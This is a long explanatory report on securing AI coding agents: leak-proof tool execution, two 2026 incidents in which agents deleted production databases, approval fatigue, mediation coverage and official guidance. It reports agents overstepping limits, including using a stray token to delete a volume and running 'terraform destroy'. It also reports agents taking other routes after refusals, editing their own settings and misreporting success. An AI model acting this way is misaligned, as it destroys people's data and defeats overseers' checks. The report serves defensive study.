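2. For the call, it makes two copies of this process. The copy that serves the text-recognition service gets only the invoice. The copy that prepares the result for the agent gets the invoice and the customer list.
3. Neither copy has its own network connection. A broker delivers requests to the service only from the copy that serves it.
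4. The broker labels the result according to everything that influenced it, passes it to the agent and deletes both copies.

The hidden code still runs, but the copy that can reach the service doesn't have the customer list, so it can't add it. If a tool needs to keep data between calls, the broker stores that data separately for each level of access.

Aun and colleagues prove that what a destination receives can't depend on data it isn't allowed to have. The proof assumes that the copies are isolated, the starting process contains no user data, and the broker and labels are correct. It doesn't cover information a tool could signal through timing.

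They then ran 51 attack cases three times against each of several defences:

| Defence | Attack runs that leaked data |
|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 of 153 |
| Signature check and labels on each reply | 108 of 153 |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 of 153 |
| The same, with a new process for each call | 15 of 153 |
| One disposable copy that receives all the data | 9 of 153 |
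| Germline execution | 0 of 153 |

The last two rows show why a clean process isn't enough when one call contains data for different destinations. In a separate test where a language model chose the tool calls, the agent completed all seven tasks under germline execution with no detected leaks. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took about 97.

Aun and colleagues wrote the 51 cases themselves and detected leaks by searching for strings they had planted in the data. Their count of zero leaks therefore depends partly on which attacks they chose, although the proof is a reason to expect similar results wherever its assumptions hold.

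The prototype works with MCP servers written in Python and running on Linux. It can't copy a tool that runs on somebody else's server, so it must treat any reply as possibly containing anything the server was ever allowed to receive. In one test, this precaution blocked three public posts by a harmless tool, whereas ordinary labels blocked one.

Germline execution leaves larger gaps for a coding agent. It doesn't cover the built-in shell, and it protects data only as well as the team has labelled it. It also treats the arguments of a tool call as public, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the model has already read the database password and writes it into an argument. The system doesn't judge whether an action is wanted, and a request to delete a database may contain no secret.

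## What should stand between an agent and production?

Production is the set of servers, databases and network settings that customers use. Many teams run a staging environment, a separate copy where they test changes first. In each of two accidents in early 2026, a coding agent deleted a production database while doing work that should have affected only staging or a few temporary resources. Both deletions happened on a cloud provider's machines, which a sandbox on the developer's laptop does not control.

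### Three routes to production

The web shop's agent could change production through a pipeline, through an infrastructure tool or by calling the cloud provider directly.

With a pipeline, the agent only has to push code. A setting elsewhere determines whether the push also releases it. The cloud provider Railway introduced a switch that shows whether the next push to a branch will start a deployment and lets the team pause deployments (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Released code runs with production credentials, so if the agent pushes a faulty script for cleaning up old orders, the script can delete records that the agent couldn't reach from the laptop.

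Terraform is a widely used infrastructure tool. The team writes text files describing the servers and databases it wants, and Terraform creates them at the provider. A state file records what Terraform manages. The `plan` command lists what Terraform would create, change or delete to make production match the description. The `apply` command carries out those changes, and `destroy` deletes everything recorded in the state file.

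An agent can also skip both and directly call the provider's API, the interface programs use to send the provider requests. One request with a valid token can delete a database.

| Route | What the agent does on the laptop | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Pushes a commit | The pipeline releases the code with its own credentials |
| Terraform | Runs a command that uses the state file | The provider creates, changes or deletes resources at Terraform's request |
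| Direct call | Sends a request with a token | The provider carries out the request |

A sandbox can block the provider's address or hide the credential. If it does neither, the provider receives a valid request and has to apply any further checks itself.

### PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and customer records, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at Railway. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task and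 deleted the volume with one request, in nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete production data. Writing for the provider, Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token covered everything in the customer's account. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits at all. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

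Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access", but the founder and the provider both describe a token that the agent found on the machine. If they are right, a team that never grants an agent production access would still have to find the tokens it has forgotten.

The accounts also disagree about whether the data was recovered. Crane wrote his post while the newest backup he could use was three months old. His customers had no record of who was arriving to collect cars, so he helped rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Techzine reports that the data from recent months could not be fully recovered, which matches the situation when Crane wrote his post. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI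 agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab also says the customer has all of it back.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. He calls this list a confession, but the model generated it after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the request. It does show that the rules were in the prompt and didn't prevent the deletion. The agent quoted two rules, one against guessing and the other about destructive Git commands, not cloud storage.

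### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses, and its platform held two and a half years of homework and projects. Fortune (2026) reported the loss of its database in March. The founder's own account, Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives this sequence for the night of 26 February:

1. Grigorev added a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. He did this against Claude's recommendation, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
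2. He was using a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. With no record of production, Terraform planned to create everything again.
3. Claude Code had begun to apply this plan before he stopped it, so some duplicate resources now existed at Amazon's cloud service, AWS.
4. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. In the meantime he copied his old Terraform folder to the new laptop.
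5. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed all of production. Grigorev didn't notice.
6. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. He let it run, and it deleted the course platform's database, network and servers.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts. The first plan contained about a hundred new resources, where he had expected five or six, and the agent was applying it while he was still thinking about the number. He also says the proposal to use `destroy` made sense to him at the time.

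Fortune names the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, but that mistake explains the duplicates, not the deletion. With the laptop's new state file, `destroy` would have removed only the duplicates. Production was at risk only after the correct state file arrived.

AWS deleted the database's snapshots along with it. To get a quick response, Grigorev moved to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill. AWS support staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

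### Which checks would have worked

Nobody has rerun either accident with different controls, so the entries below are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Check | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Failed | Failed, although Grigorev had told the agent not to touch production |
| Sandbox that limits only file changes | No effect on the request | No effect, since the state file was in the working folder |
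| Blocking access to credential files | Would have stopped it if the block covered the unrelated file | Little use, since the task required access to AWS |
| Credential limited to the task's environment | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it if the new website had its own AWS account |
| Approval of the command | Uncertain, since the request identified the volume only by a code | Failed in effect, since he saw the proposal and let it run |
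| Approval of a full list of deletions | Would probably have revealed a production volume | Would probably have revealed the production database |
| Delayed deletion | Would have let PocketOS undo it | Would have let him undo it |

A limited credential has the best record in this table, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. The provider's controls matter when no such credential exists or when somebody forgets about an old credential.

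### Separate accounts need separate credentials

PocketOS's staging environment didn't protect production because the agent found a token that worked in both. Separating the environments protects production only if none of the credentials the agent can reach work there. Railway's project tokens can be limited to one environment, and a broker can issue short-lived credentials with the same limit.

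At DataTalks.Club, development and production shared one Terraform state and one AWS account. Grigorev told Rootly that a team should use separate AWS accounts so that an agent working in development cannot reach production. He was working alone and considered that too much overhead, so he only moved the new website into its own Terraform project. One `destroy` can no longer delete both systems, but an agent with his AWS credentials could still delete the course platform by calling AWS directly.

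Some account controls protect only against people. In January, Railway (2026) announced a login rule that lets administrators require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, from every member of a workspace. API tokens still work without it, so an agent that finds a token can use it without providing a second factor.

In the web shop, the team could keep only a staging credential on the laptop and leave the production credential with the pipeline. The agent could then delete all of staging without affecting customers. It could still reach production through the pipeline, so the branch that starts a release needs its own protection.

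### Deletion protection

With deletion protection, the provider won't delete a resource until somebody turns the protection off. Grigorev turned it on for his database in AWS and added a similar setting in Terraform. He notes that anyone with the right access can remove both from the command line, so they mainly prevent accidents.

That would have been enough to prevent his accident, because nobody intended to delete the database. It is less reliable if the agent treats the refusal as an error to fix, because the same credential may let it turn the protection off. Only an account that the agent can't use should therefore have permission to change the setting. The Terraform setting is even weaker if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

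Prisma, a company that makes database tools, has added a similar check: when its tool detects an agent, it refuses to run its most destructive commands until a human consents. Prisma considers this insufficient and wants a design in which nobody can start the catastrophic action. It was promoting a new version with such a design, but the objection is sound, because the check applies only when an agent uses Prisma's tool and the tool recognises it as an agent.

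### Delayed deletion

Railway already had a safeguard that would have saved PocketOS a weekend of work. When a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Another customer had already asked for help after losing a volume around 13 April, and in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the API bypassed the safeguard. This was a failure of complete mediation by Railway, because only one of the two routes to deletion had the delay.

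By 1 May Railway had added the delay to the API. It also began delaying deletion of a volume's backups. In a separate post on how the delay works, Abdelwahab shows a program that calculates a deletion time and marks the volume for removal at that time.

The delay causes some inconvenience. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user couldn't redeploy a service because the old volume still counted towards the account's storage. Another user saw a deleted volume still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. meirelon points out in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the success message didn't mention the 48-hour delay. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful method, so the reply to a delete request should state that the deletion is pending and when it will happen.

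Somebody also has to notice the loss within two days. The delay applies only to volumes, so it wouldn't help if an agent connected to the database and emptied a table.

### Backups under another authority

Both founders' backups disappeared from view with their data. They recovered because their providers held other copies that the customers' credentials couldn't delete. AWS had its hidden snapshot, and Abdelwahab says Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. Neither founder knew about these copies beforehand, and Crane still had no answer about recovery 30 hours after the deletion. A team needs its own separate copy because it can't include one it doesn't know about in its recovery plan.

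Grigorev now exports a backup every night to separate storage that Terraform doesn't manage. The storage keeps earlier versions of deleted files. A nightly job also tests the latest automated backup by creating a new database from it and running a simple query. The job then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. If production fails, he can switch to this copy.

This protects him well against another `destroy`. But the new backups are in the same AWS account, so a credential with full access could probably delete them too. For stronger protection, the web shop could copy its backups to a second account where it can add backups but not remove them, and keep that account's credentials off the laptop.

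A backup also lacks any data added or changed after it was made. The last nightly snapshot at DataTalks.Club was about 21 hours old when the database disappeared. A course platform might accept losing a day of homework, but losing a day of orders would be more serious for a shop.

### Approving a plan instead of a command

Grigorev let a command run without seeing what it would delete. The command didn't list any resources, and the state file that determined what it would delete had changed since he last thought about it. If Terraform had first produced a plan and he had read it, he would have seen the production database among the deletions.

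Reading a plan isn't enough if the agent can then execute something different. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later apply exactly that file, and it rejects the file if the recorded state has changed in between. The web shop could use this as follows:

1. The agent edits the infrastructure files and pushes them to a draft branch.
2. A job with permission to read production, but not change it, creates a plan and saves it.
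3. A person reviews the plan and approves it.
4. A second job, which holds the production credential, applies the saved plan.
5. If the files or the state have changed, the second job stops and the process starts again with a new plan.

The approval then covers one set of changes, much as Jing's single-use credentials each cover one exact action. At DataTalks.Club, the old state file would have invalidated any plan made before it arrived. The agent never holds the production credential, so it can't apply anything without approval.

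Grigorev mentions one ready-made tool, Atlantis, which a team can use to ensure that Terraform changes reach production only through its pipeline. He considers it excessive for someone working alone, who would be approving their own requests. Instead, he no longer lets the agent write Terraform files, and he generates each plan, reads it and runs the commands himself.

Railway has a similar feature called staged changes, which collects changes to a project for the user to review before deploying them. The PocketOS agent never encountered this review step because the older API request it used took effect immediately. A provider that offers a review step has to apply it to every request that can cause the same damage, or let customers disable the requests that skip it.

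A plan can show that Terraform will replace a server, but not what the new code on that server will do to the orders in the database.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Approval prompts usually show a command. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user didn't have enough information to judge the action because the prompt showed the command but not its effects. The problem is worse for cloud requests, which may identify their target only by a string of letters and digits.

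*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems make it clearer whether an action is reversible and distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The PocketOS token, for example, allowed the deletion even though nobody had asked for it. The paper also recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, since an agent that receives only a "no" may try another way to do the same thing.

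For a deletion in the web shop, a useful request for approval would contain:

- the resource's ordinary name and whether it belongs to production
- what uses it now, and when it last changed
- everything else that would disappear with it, including backups
- whether the team could undo the deletion, and for how long
- the task the agent was given, so the reviewer can compare the two

The provider or the pipeline should supply the first four items, because an agent that has confused staging with production will describe its own request wrongly.

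The confirmation also has to come from a person. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and his examples include typing the volume's name, a text message and an email. But an agent can easily type a name. A message to somebody's phone is better, provided the agent can't read or answer it.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

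Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had no systems of their own at risk. A developer asked to approve deleting their own database might be more careful. But the testers missed 86% of the commands, so a developer could be much more careful than they were and still miss many.

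Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules they wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than requiring approval for each action or letting a model decide.

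*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that even careful developers approve agents' actions without a close look. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to do so (70% against 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much they used agents. The respondents were volunteers reporting on themselves, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

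A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, the same mode Grigorev used.

Anthropic nevertheless advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That seems inconsistent with its own experiment, unless the review differs from an ordinary prompt, and some evidence suggests it can. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they receive, compared with 3% of permission requests, although many of those rejections probably concern design rather than safety. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve changes to deployment or production settings without close review. A reviewer is more likely to catch a mistake in a short list of changes shown a few times a week than in the hundredth command of the day. But none of these studies tested people on real production plans, so a team shouldn't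 rely on the reviewer to make up for a credential with too much access.

### The cost of waiting

Approvals also slow the work that makes agents useful. Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because developers can't start a large task and walk away if they have to keep approving actions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. An agent that stopped at 10:05 p.m. to ask about a test run would have done nothing more until someone answered. Anthropic says that organisations' auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, but those users may have been more productive already, and more pull requests don't always mean more finished work.

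Supervision also takes effort. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Too many approval prompts can make people less safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. One way to escape it is to turn the prompts off. Even after losing his database, Grigorev told Rootly that he didn't want to go back to working without agents because they save so much time.

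The developers' case is strongest for work that a team can undo, which is most of what an agent does if it has only a staging credential. Developers also seem willing to wait when a change is risky. In the same survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

For the web shop, waiting until morning to release the discount fix means another night of wrong totals. The team may reasonably let the pipeline release a small, tested change to the price calculation without human approval, if the pipeline can quickly restore the previous version. Deleting a database volume can nearly always wait until morning, so the agent can leave the deletion plan for review and continue with other work.

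## What would complete coverage require, and how much does a gap cost?

A team can put its current production token behind a broker and still leave production exposed, because the agent may find an older token in a forgotten file, as happened at PocketOS. To check whether its controls are complete, the team has to start with an outcome it wants to prevent and work back through everything that could cause it.

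### Coverage as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by lines or arrows. Here the points are the agent, the protected effect, and all the programs, services and people in between. An arrow leads from one point to another if the first can make the second act. For example, arrows lead from the agent to the shell, from the shell to Git, and from Git to the hosting service.

An effect is fully mediated only if every path from the agent to it crosses an enforcement point that can decide about that effect. Let G be the graph, *a* the agent, *e* the effect, and M the set of enforcement points that can decide about *e*. Then *e* is fully mediated exactly when removing M from G leaves no path from *a* to *e*.

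An enforcement point belongs in M only if it meets these conditions:

- It receives the request before the effect happens and can refuse it.
- It has the information that separates a permitted request from a forbidden one. A filter that receives only a hostname can't decide which branch a push may change.
- The agent can't change its rules or turn it off.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, which is more than a small team can list. With a graph, the team can take one effect at a time, starting with the few that would do the most harm.

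### Routes to the main branch

Suppose the web shop's team wants no change to reach its main branch without a person's approval. The agent could bring about such a change in at least eight ways:

| Kind of route | Possible check near the agent |
|---|---|
| Git in the terminal | Command check in the harness |
| A script, test or library that contacts the repository server | Sandbox |
| A tool on an MCP server | MCP gateway |
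| A web request to the hosting service | Network proxy that decrypts traffic |
| A logged-in browser that the agent controls | Check in the browser tool |
| A file the agent changed, which another program runs later | File rule at the time of the change |
| A pipeline job with write access, which the agent's work triggers | None |
| A colleague who merges the agent's proposal | None |

Covering these routes on the agent's laptop would take about six different checks, and each would have to recognise a change to the main branch in a different form. The checks would still miss changes made by the pipeline or the colleague, because neither acts on that laptop.

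All eight routes end with the hosting service moving the branch, so one branch rule there can cover them all. On the laptop, the routes are mostly separate and need separate checks. The general principle is Menger's theorem, a 1927 result in graph theory that the smallest number of points that block every path equals the largest number of paths that share no intermediate point. Here both numbers are one, because every route passes through the hosting service.

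The rule still has to meet the conditions for belonging in M. At Bashi AI, agent sessions using an administrator's account lifted the branch rules, so the settings page became another route to the main branch. GitHub's record there also didn't show whether an approval came from a person or an agent.

For some other effects, the paths meet at the beginning. Before the team's customer list can leave the laptop, a process has to read the file. The list could then go to any server on the internet, so the team can't put a check at the receiving end. A rule against reading the file is therefore a better safeguard than a filter on outgoing traffic, which would have to recognise the list in whatever form it left.

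The graph also changes over time. A new MCP server, pipeline job or token can add an arrow that the team didn't consider when it drew the graph. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. A team could do the same with its tokens and tools.

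### An inventory of checks

The table lists what a team would need to intercept for each kind of access. The last three rows cover things teams can easily leave out.

| Access | What to intercept | Where | Context the check needs | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Every program start | A gate that runs exactly what it checked, such as ShellPlan, inside a sandbox | The program, its final arguments and the task | Refuse the command and ask the developer; keep the sandbox on |
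| Files | Every read, write, rename and deletion by any process | The operating system or a staging filesystem | The file's actual location and which programs load it later | Refuse access and leave the originals unchanged |
| Git | Every change to a shared branch or its rules | The hosting service | The branch, the exact commits and who approved them | Leave the branch where it is |
| Deployment | Every change to production or to the pipeline definition | The pipeline and the cloud provider | The environment, the full list of changes and whether the team can undo them | Keep the current version running |
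| Secrets | Every use of a credential | A broker outside the sandbox | The destination, the operation and the task | Don't attach the secret |
| Network | Every connection | The sandbox's only exit | The destination, the type of request and whether the agent has read private data | Refuse the connection |
| Background processes | Every process that outlives its tool call | The operating system | Which session started it | End every process from that session |
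| Sub-agents | Their creation and everything they do | The same points as for the first agent | The first agent's permissions and the smaller task | Don't start the sub-agent |
| The agent's own settings | Every change to permission rules, hooks, tools or saved sessions | The operating system, with the files under another account | Whether a person asked for the change | Keep the last approved version |

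The last column follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. To test what happens when a reviewing model breaks down, Li and colleagues sent five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection, to the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both harnesses retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action every time.

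Refusing an action can itself do harm during an outage. If the approval service is down and customers can't order, someone must be able to restore the previous version of the shop. That person needs a recorded emergency route that the agent can't use.

### Background processes, sub-agents and settings

A tool call can start a program that keeps running after the call ends. The harness no longer checks what that program does, although limits enforced by the kernel still apply. Li and colleagues tried to stop such programs in three products, with five runs in each. Codex CLI stopped them. Gemini CLI could list them but had no tool for stopping them. Claude Code reported that it had stopped the task, but the process kept running. A team that needs a dependable way to stop everything can run the agent in a container or virtual machine and shut that down.

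Many harnesses also let an agent start sub-agents that each do part of the task. In all 45 runs that tested this, the sub-agent could write outside the project if and only if the agent that started it could. Starting a sub-agent therefore didn't get around the limits, but the sub-agent didn't get narrower permissions either. In the web shop, a sub-agent that only looks up documentation would have the same permissions as the one that edits the code.

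A check also can't rely on a sub-agent's report to identify who wrote it. In one of the three products, a false sender label inside the report looked the same as a real one. The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys so that other systems can verify which agent sent a request.

When Li and colleagues turned off permission checks, all three agents could write to their own settings files. One could also do this in a mode that automatically approves only edits. The researchers didn't test whether the products would then apply the changed settings. Even so, if an agent can write to its settings file, the team can't count the harness's checks as part of the cut. Under the joint guidance, organisations should prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

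### What agents lack compared with operating systems

Some protected effects happen inside the agent's own records. For example, a harness may load a false note from the agent's memory as an instruction in later sessions, and no outside service can block it. Li and colleagues' *Ring-0 by Default* looked for missing protections of this kind by taking 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and searching documentation, source code and research for their counterparts in agents.

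| Verdict | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matched | 11 | Reading a file |
| Present, but with weaker protection | 26 | A reliable way to identify a running task |
| Present, but works differently | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its running state |
| Missing | 65 | A memory limit for each task |

Seven of the 11 matches are ordinary functions. The other four are protections, such as sandboxing, that act at the boundary between the agent and the computer. The missing mechanisms include all six for limiting resource use and five of the six for networking. Access checks sit in individual tools rather than in the process, as the earlier example of a refused file write showed.

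Li and colleagues reached 84 of the 116 verdicts by analysis alone. They tested 25 mechanisms and changed two verdicts, both from "missing" to "weaker protection". If the untested verdicts were wrong equally often, at least half the mechanisms would still be missing.

The count is less useful for judging how dangerous the gaps are, because it weights a missing debugger the same as a missing privilege boundary. Agents also run on real operating systems, which have memory limits and file permissions that a team can apply from outside the agent. Li and colleagues reply that a sandbox around the whole agent adds no protection within the agent.

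### A simple model of a gap

Suppose checks cover a share c of an agent's attempts to cause a forbidden effect. The other attempts, a share of 1 − c, succeed. The checks refuse every attempt they cover, but with probability r the refused agent then reaches the effect by an uncovered route. The probability that the effect occurs is:

P = (1 − c) + c·r

If c is 0.8 and a refused agent always gives up, P is 20%. If half of the refused agents find another route, P is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The table gives more examples:

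| Coverage | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.8 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| c = 0.95 | 5% | 28.8% | 52.5% |
| c = 0.99 | 1% | 25.8% | 50.5% |

The formula can also be written as P = r + (1 − c)(1 − r), so better coverage can't bring P below r while any route remains uncovered. Closing the last route reduces r to zero. When r is 0.5, covering the first 99% of attempts roughly halves the risk, and closing the last route removes the rest.

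These numbers are illustrative, and the model makes several assumptions:

- **The checks never miss a forbidden attempt that they cover.** If they catch only a share d, then P = (1 − c) + c(1 − d) + c·d·r. With d = 0.9, the 60% becomes 64%.
- **Uncovered routes always work.** In practice some will fail for other reasons, which lowers P.
- **Coverage doesn't depend on what the agent knows.** An attacker who knows about a gap will use it first, which brings c close to zero.
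- **Nobody intervenes after a refusal.** If the refusal alerts a person who stops the agent, r is lower.
- **P describes one episode.** With P at 20%, the chance of at least one success in five independent episodes is 67%.

Four runs in Li and colleagues' experiments give some evidence about r. In each, a tool blocked a file write, and the agent wrote the file with another tool. With so few cases, the true share could be as low as about 51%. The agent's task was to write that file, so r may be lower when the forbidden effect is only incidental to the work.

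The value also depends on the harness. In another experiment, three products used the same model and had the same unchecked route to a server. The agent took that route in five of five runs with one product, one of five with another and none with the third. The wording of a refusal may matter too. One reviewer mistakenly refused a harmless action and told the agent that it might try another tool, which invites the behaviour that r measures. By contrast, when ActPlane explained violations to the agent, the agent corrected its behaviour after nearly every one.

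A low r can conflict with getting work done. Strong models did well under ShellPlan because they usually found another way to write a refused command, and the same persistence could lead them to bypass a check the team wants them to respect.

The joint guidance recommends regularly testing how well an agent can bypass its safeguards. A team could do this in a copy of its project by blocking the usual way to change a harmless marker file and counting how often the agent still changes it.

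National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that NIST, the US standards agency, published with the NSA and CISA in October 2026. The agencies advise developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, which means expecting a high r. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

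### False assurance from a clean log

A gap also makes a team's records misleading. If the web shop's gateway log contains no push to the main branch, a push may still have happened by another route.

A clean log is weaker evidence that an agent made no forbidden changes when the log misses more of them. To use made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent made a forbidden change this month, and the log would record such a change 80% of the time. If the log shows no such change, the chance that one happened falls to 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. If the log would record only 40% of such changes, the chance falls to about 6%. Someone who wrongly believes that the log is complete would put it at zero.

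The agent's own account can also be wrong. Steinder and Franke warn that capable agents under pressure may report success they didn't achieve or hide evidence of failure. Li and colleagues add that an agent can claim to have run a command it never ran.

Comparing logs from two layers can reveal both problems. One log should come from near the agent, such as the harness or gateway, and the other from the system where the effect happens. For changes to the main branch, the team would compare the gateway's log with the hosting service's:

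| Gateway log | Hosting service log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed change | Same change | The request crossed the gateway as intended |
| Nothing | Change | The change took another route, or someone else used the agent's account |
| Allowed change | Nothing | The request failed later |
| Refused change | Same change | The agent found another route after the refusal |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing happened, or both logs missed it |

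The comparison also provides numbers for the gap model. If the hosting service recorded 50 changes from the agent's account in a month and the gateway recorded only 40 of them, the gateway missed a fifth of the changes. We can estimate r from the refusals that were followed by the same change.

Manji found the agents' approvals at Bashi AI in a similar way, by combining GitHub's records with session transcripts.

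For the comparison to work, the agent needs its own account, as Manji recommends. The logs also need a shared identifier, such as the commit hash, and the agent must not be able to write to either log. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent with permission to install updates across a company's computers. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

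They also warn that agents produce very large, repetitive logs. A team can keep the work manageable by comparing only protected effects, since the web shop's main branch, for example, may change only a few times a day.

The receiving system's log is also useful to organisations that don't control the agent. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the October practices leave the victims of rogue agents exposed. It advises checking an agent's account of what it did against the log of the system that received its requests.

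### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance comes closest to recommending complete coverage, with security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, a central decision on each request, and monitoring of the agent's internal operations as well as its inputs and outputs. It also notes that tools may act outside the area a system monitors, which is the gap a tool-call log leaves.

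The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Repairing the discount calculation in a sandbox would probably qualify, but releasing the repair to customers without human approval probably wouldn't. Many teams would therefore have to change how they use coding agents to follow this advice strictly.

For lists of specific threats, the guidance refers readers to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, including the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The agencies caution that OWASP's 2025 list for language models focuses on weaknesses in the models and may not fully cover attacks specific to agents.

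NIST has published design principles for agents' identities in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for:

- a separate identity for each agent, traceable to whoever started it
- access that is minimal, temporary and revocable
- a separation between what the agent may do and what it decides to try
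- a record of its actions that it can't alter

NIST also states that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend minimal privileges, a monitored gateway for network traffic and a quick way to stop an agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm a problem is contained before letting agents resume work. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents. They define a control incident as an agent acting without instruction, and they count a prompt injection as an instruction. A team that prepared only for control incidents would therefore not be prepared for prompt injection, one of the main dangers to a coding agent.

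More detailed standards are still in preparation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The project lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases, but the only overlay document it has posted is an outline for predictive AI. NIST (2026) has also published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to study how logging should change for AI systems.

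### Are partial checks still worth having?

Few teams will ever cover every path, and a standard of complete mediation can make useful controls look worthless. Partial checks still prevent accidents. An agent that mistakes a folder for temporary files has no special reason to delete that folder, so it will often move on after one refusal. If checks cover 80% of such mistakes and r is only 0.05, the damage happens in 24% of cases and the checks prevent the rest.

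The benefit of partial checks is less certain when the forbidden action would help the agent finish its task. The PocketOS agent, for example, ran into a credential problem and looked for a way around it. Partial checks are weakest against an attacker who knows where the gaps are.

Adding a second partial check helps only if it covers routes the first one misses. Suppose two checks each cover 80% of attempts. If their gaps are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of attempts get past both. If both have the same gap because neither covers actions performed by a test run, the second adds nothing and 20% still get through. Two checks on the text of a tool call will probably have the same gaps, which is less likely with a text check and a sandbox.

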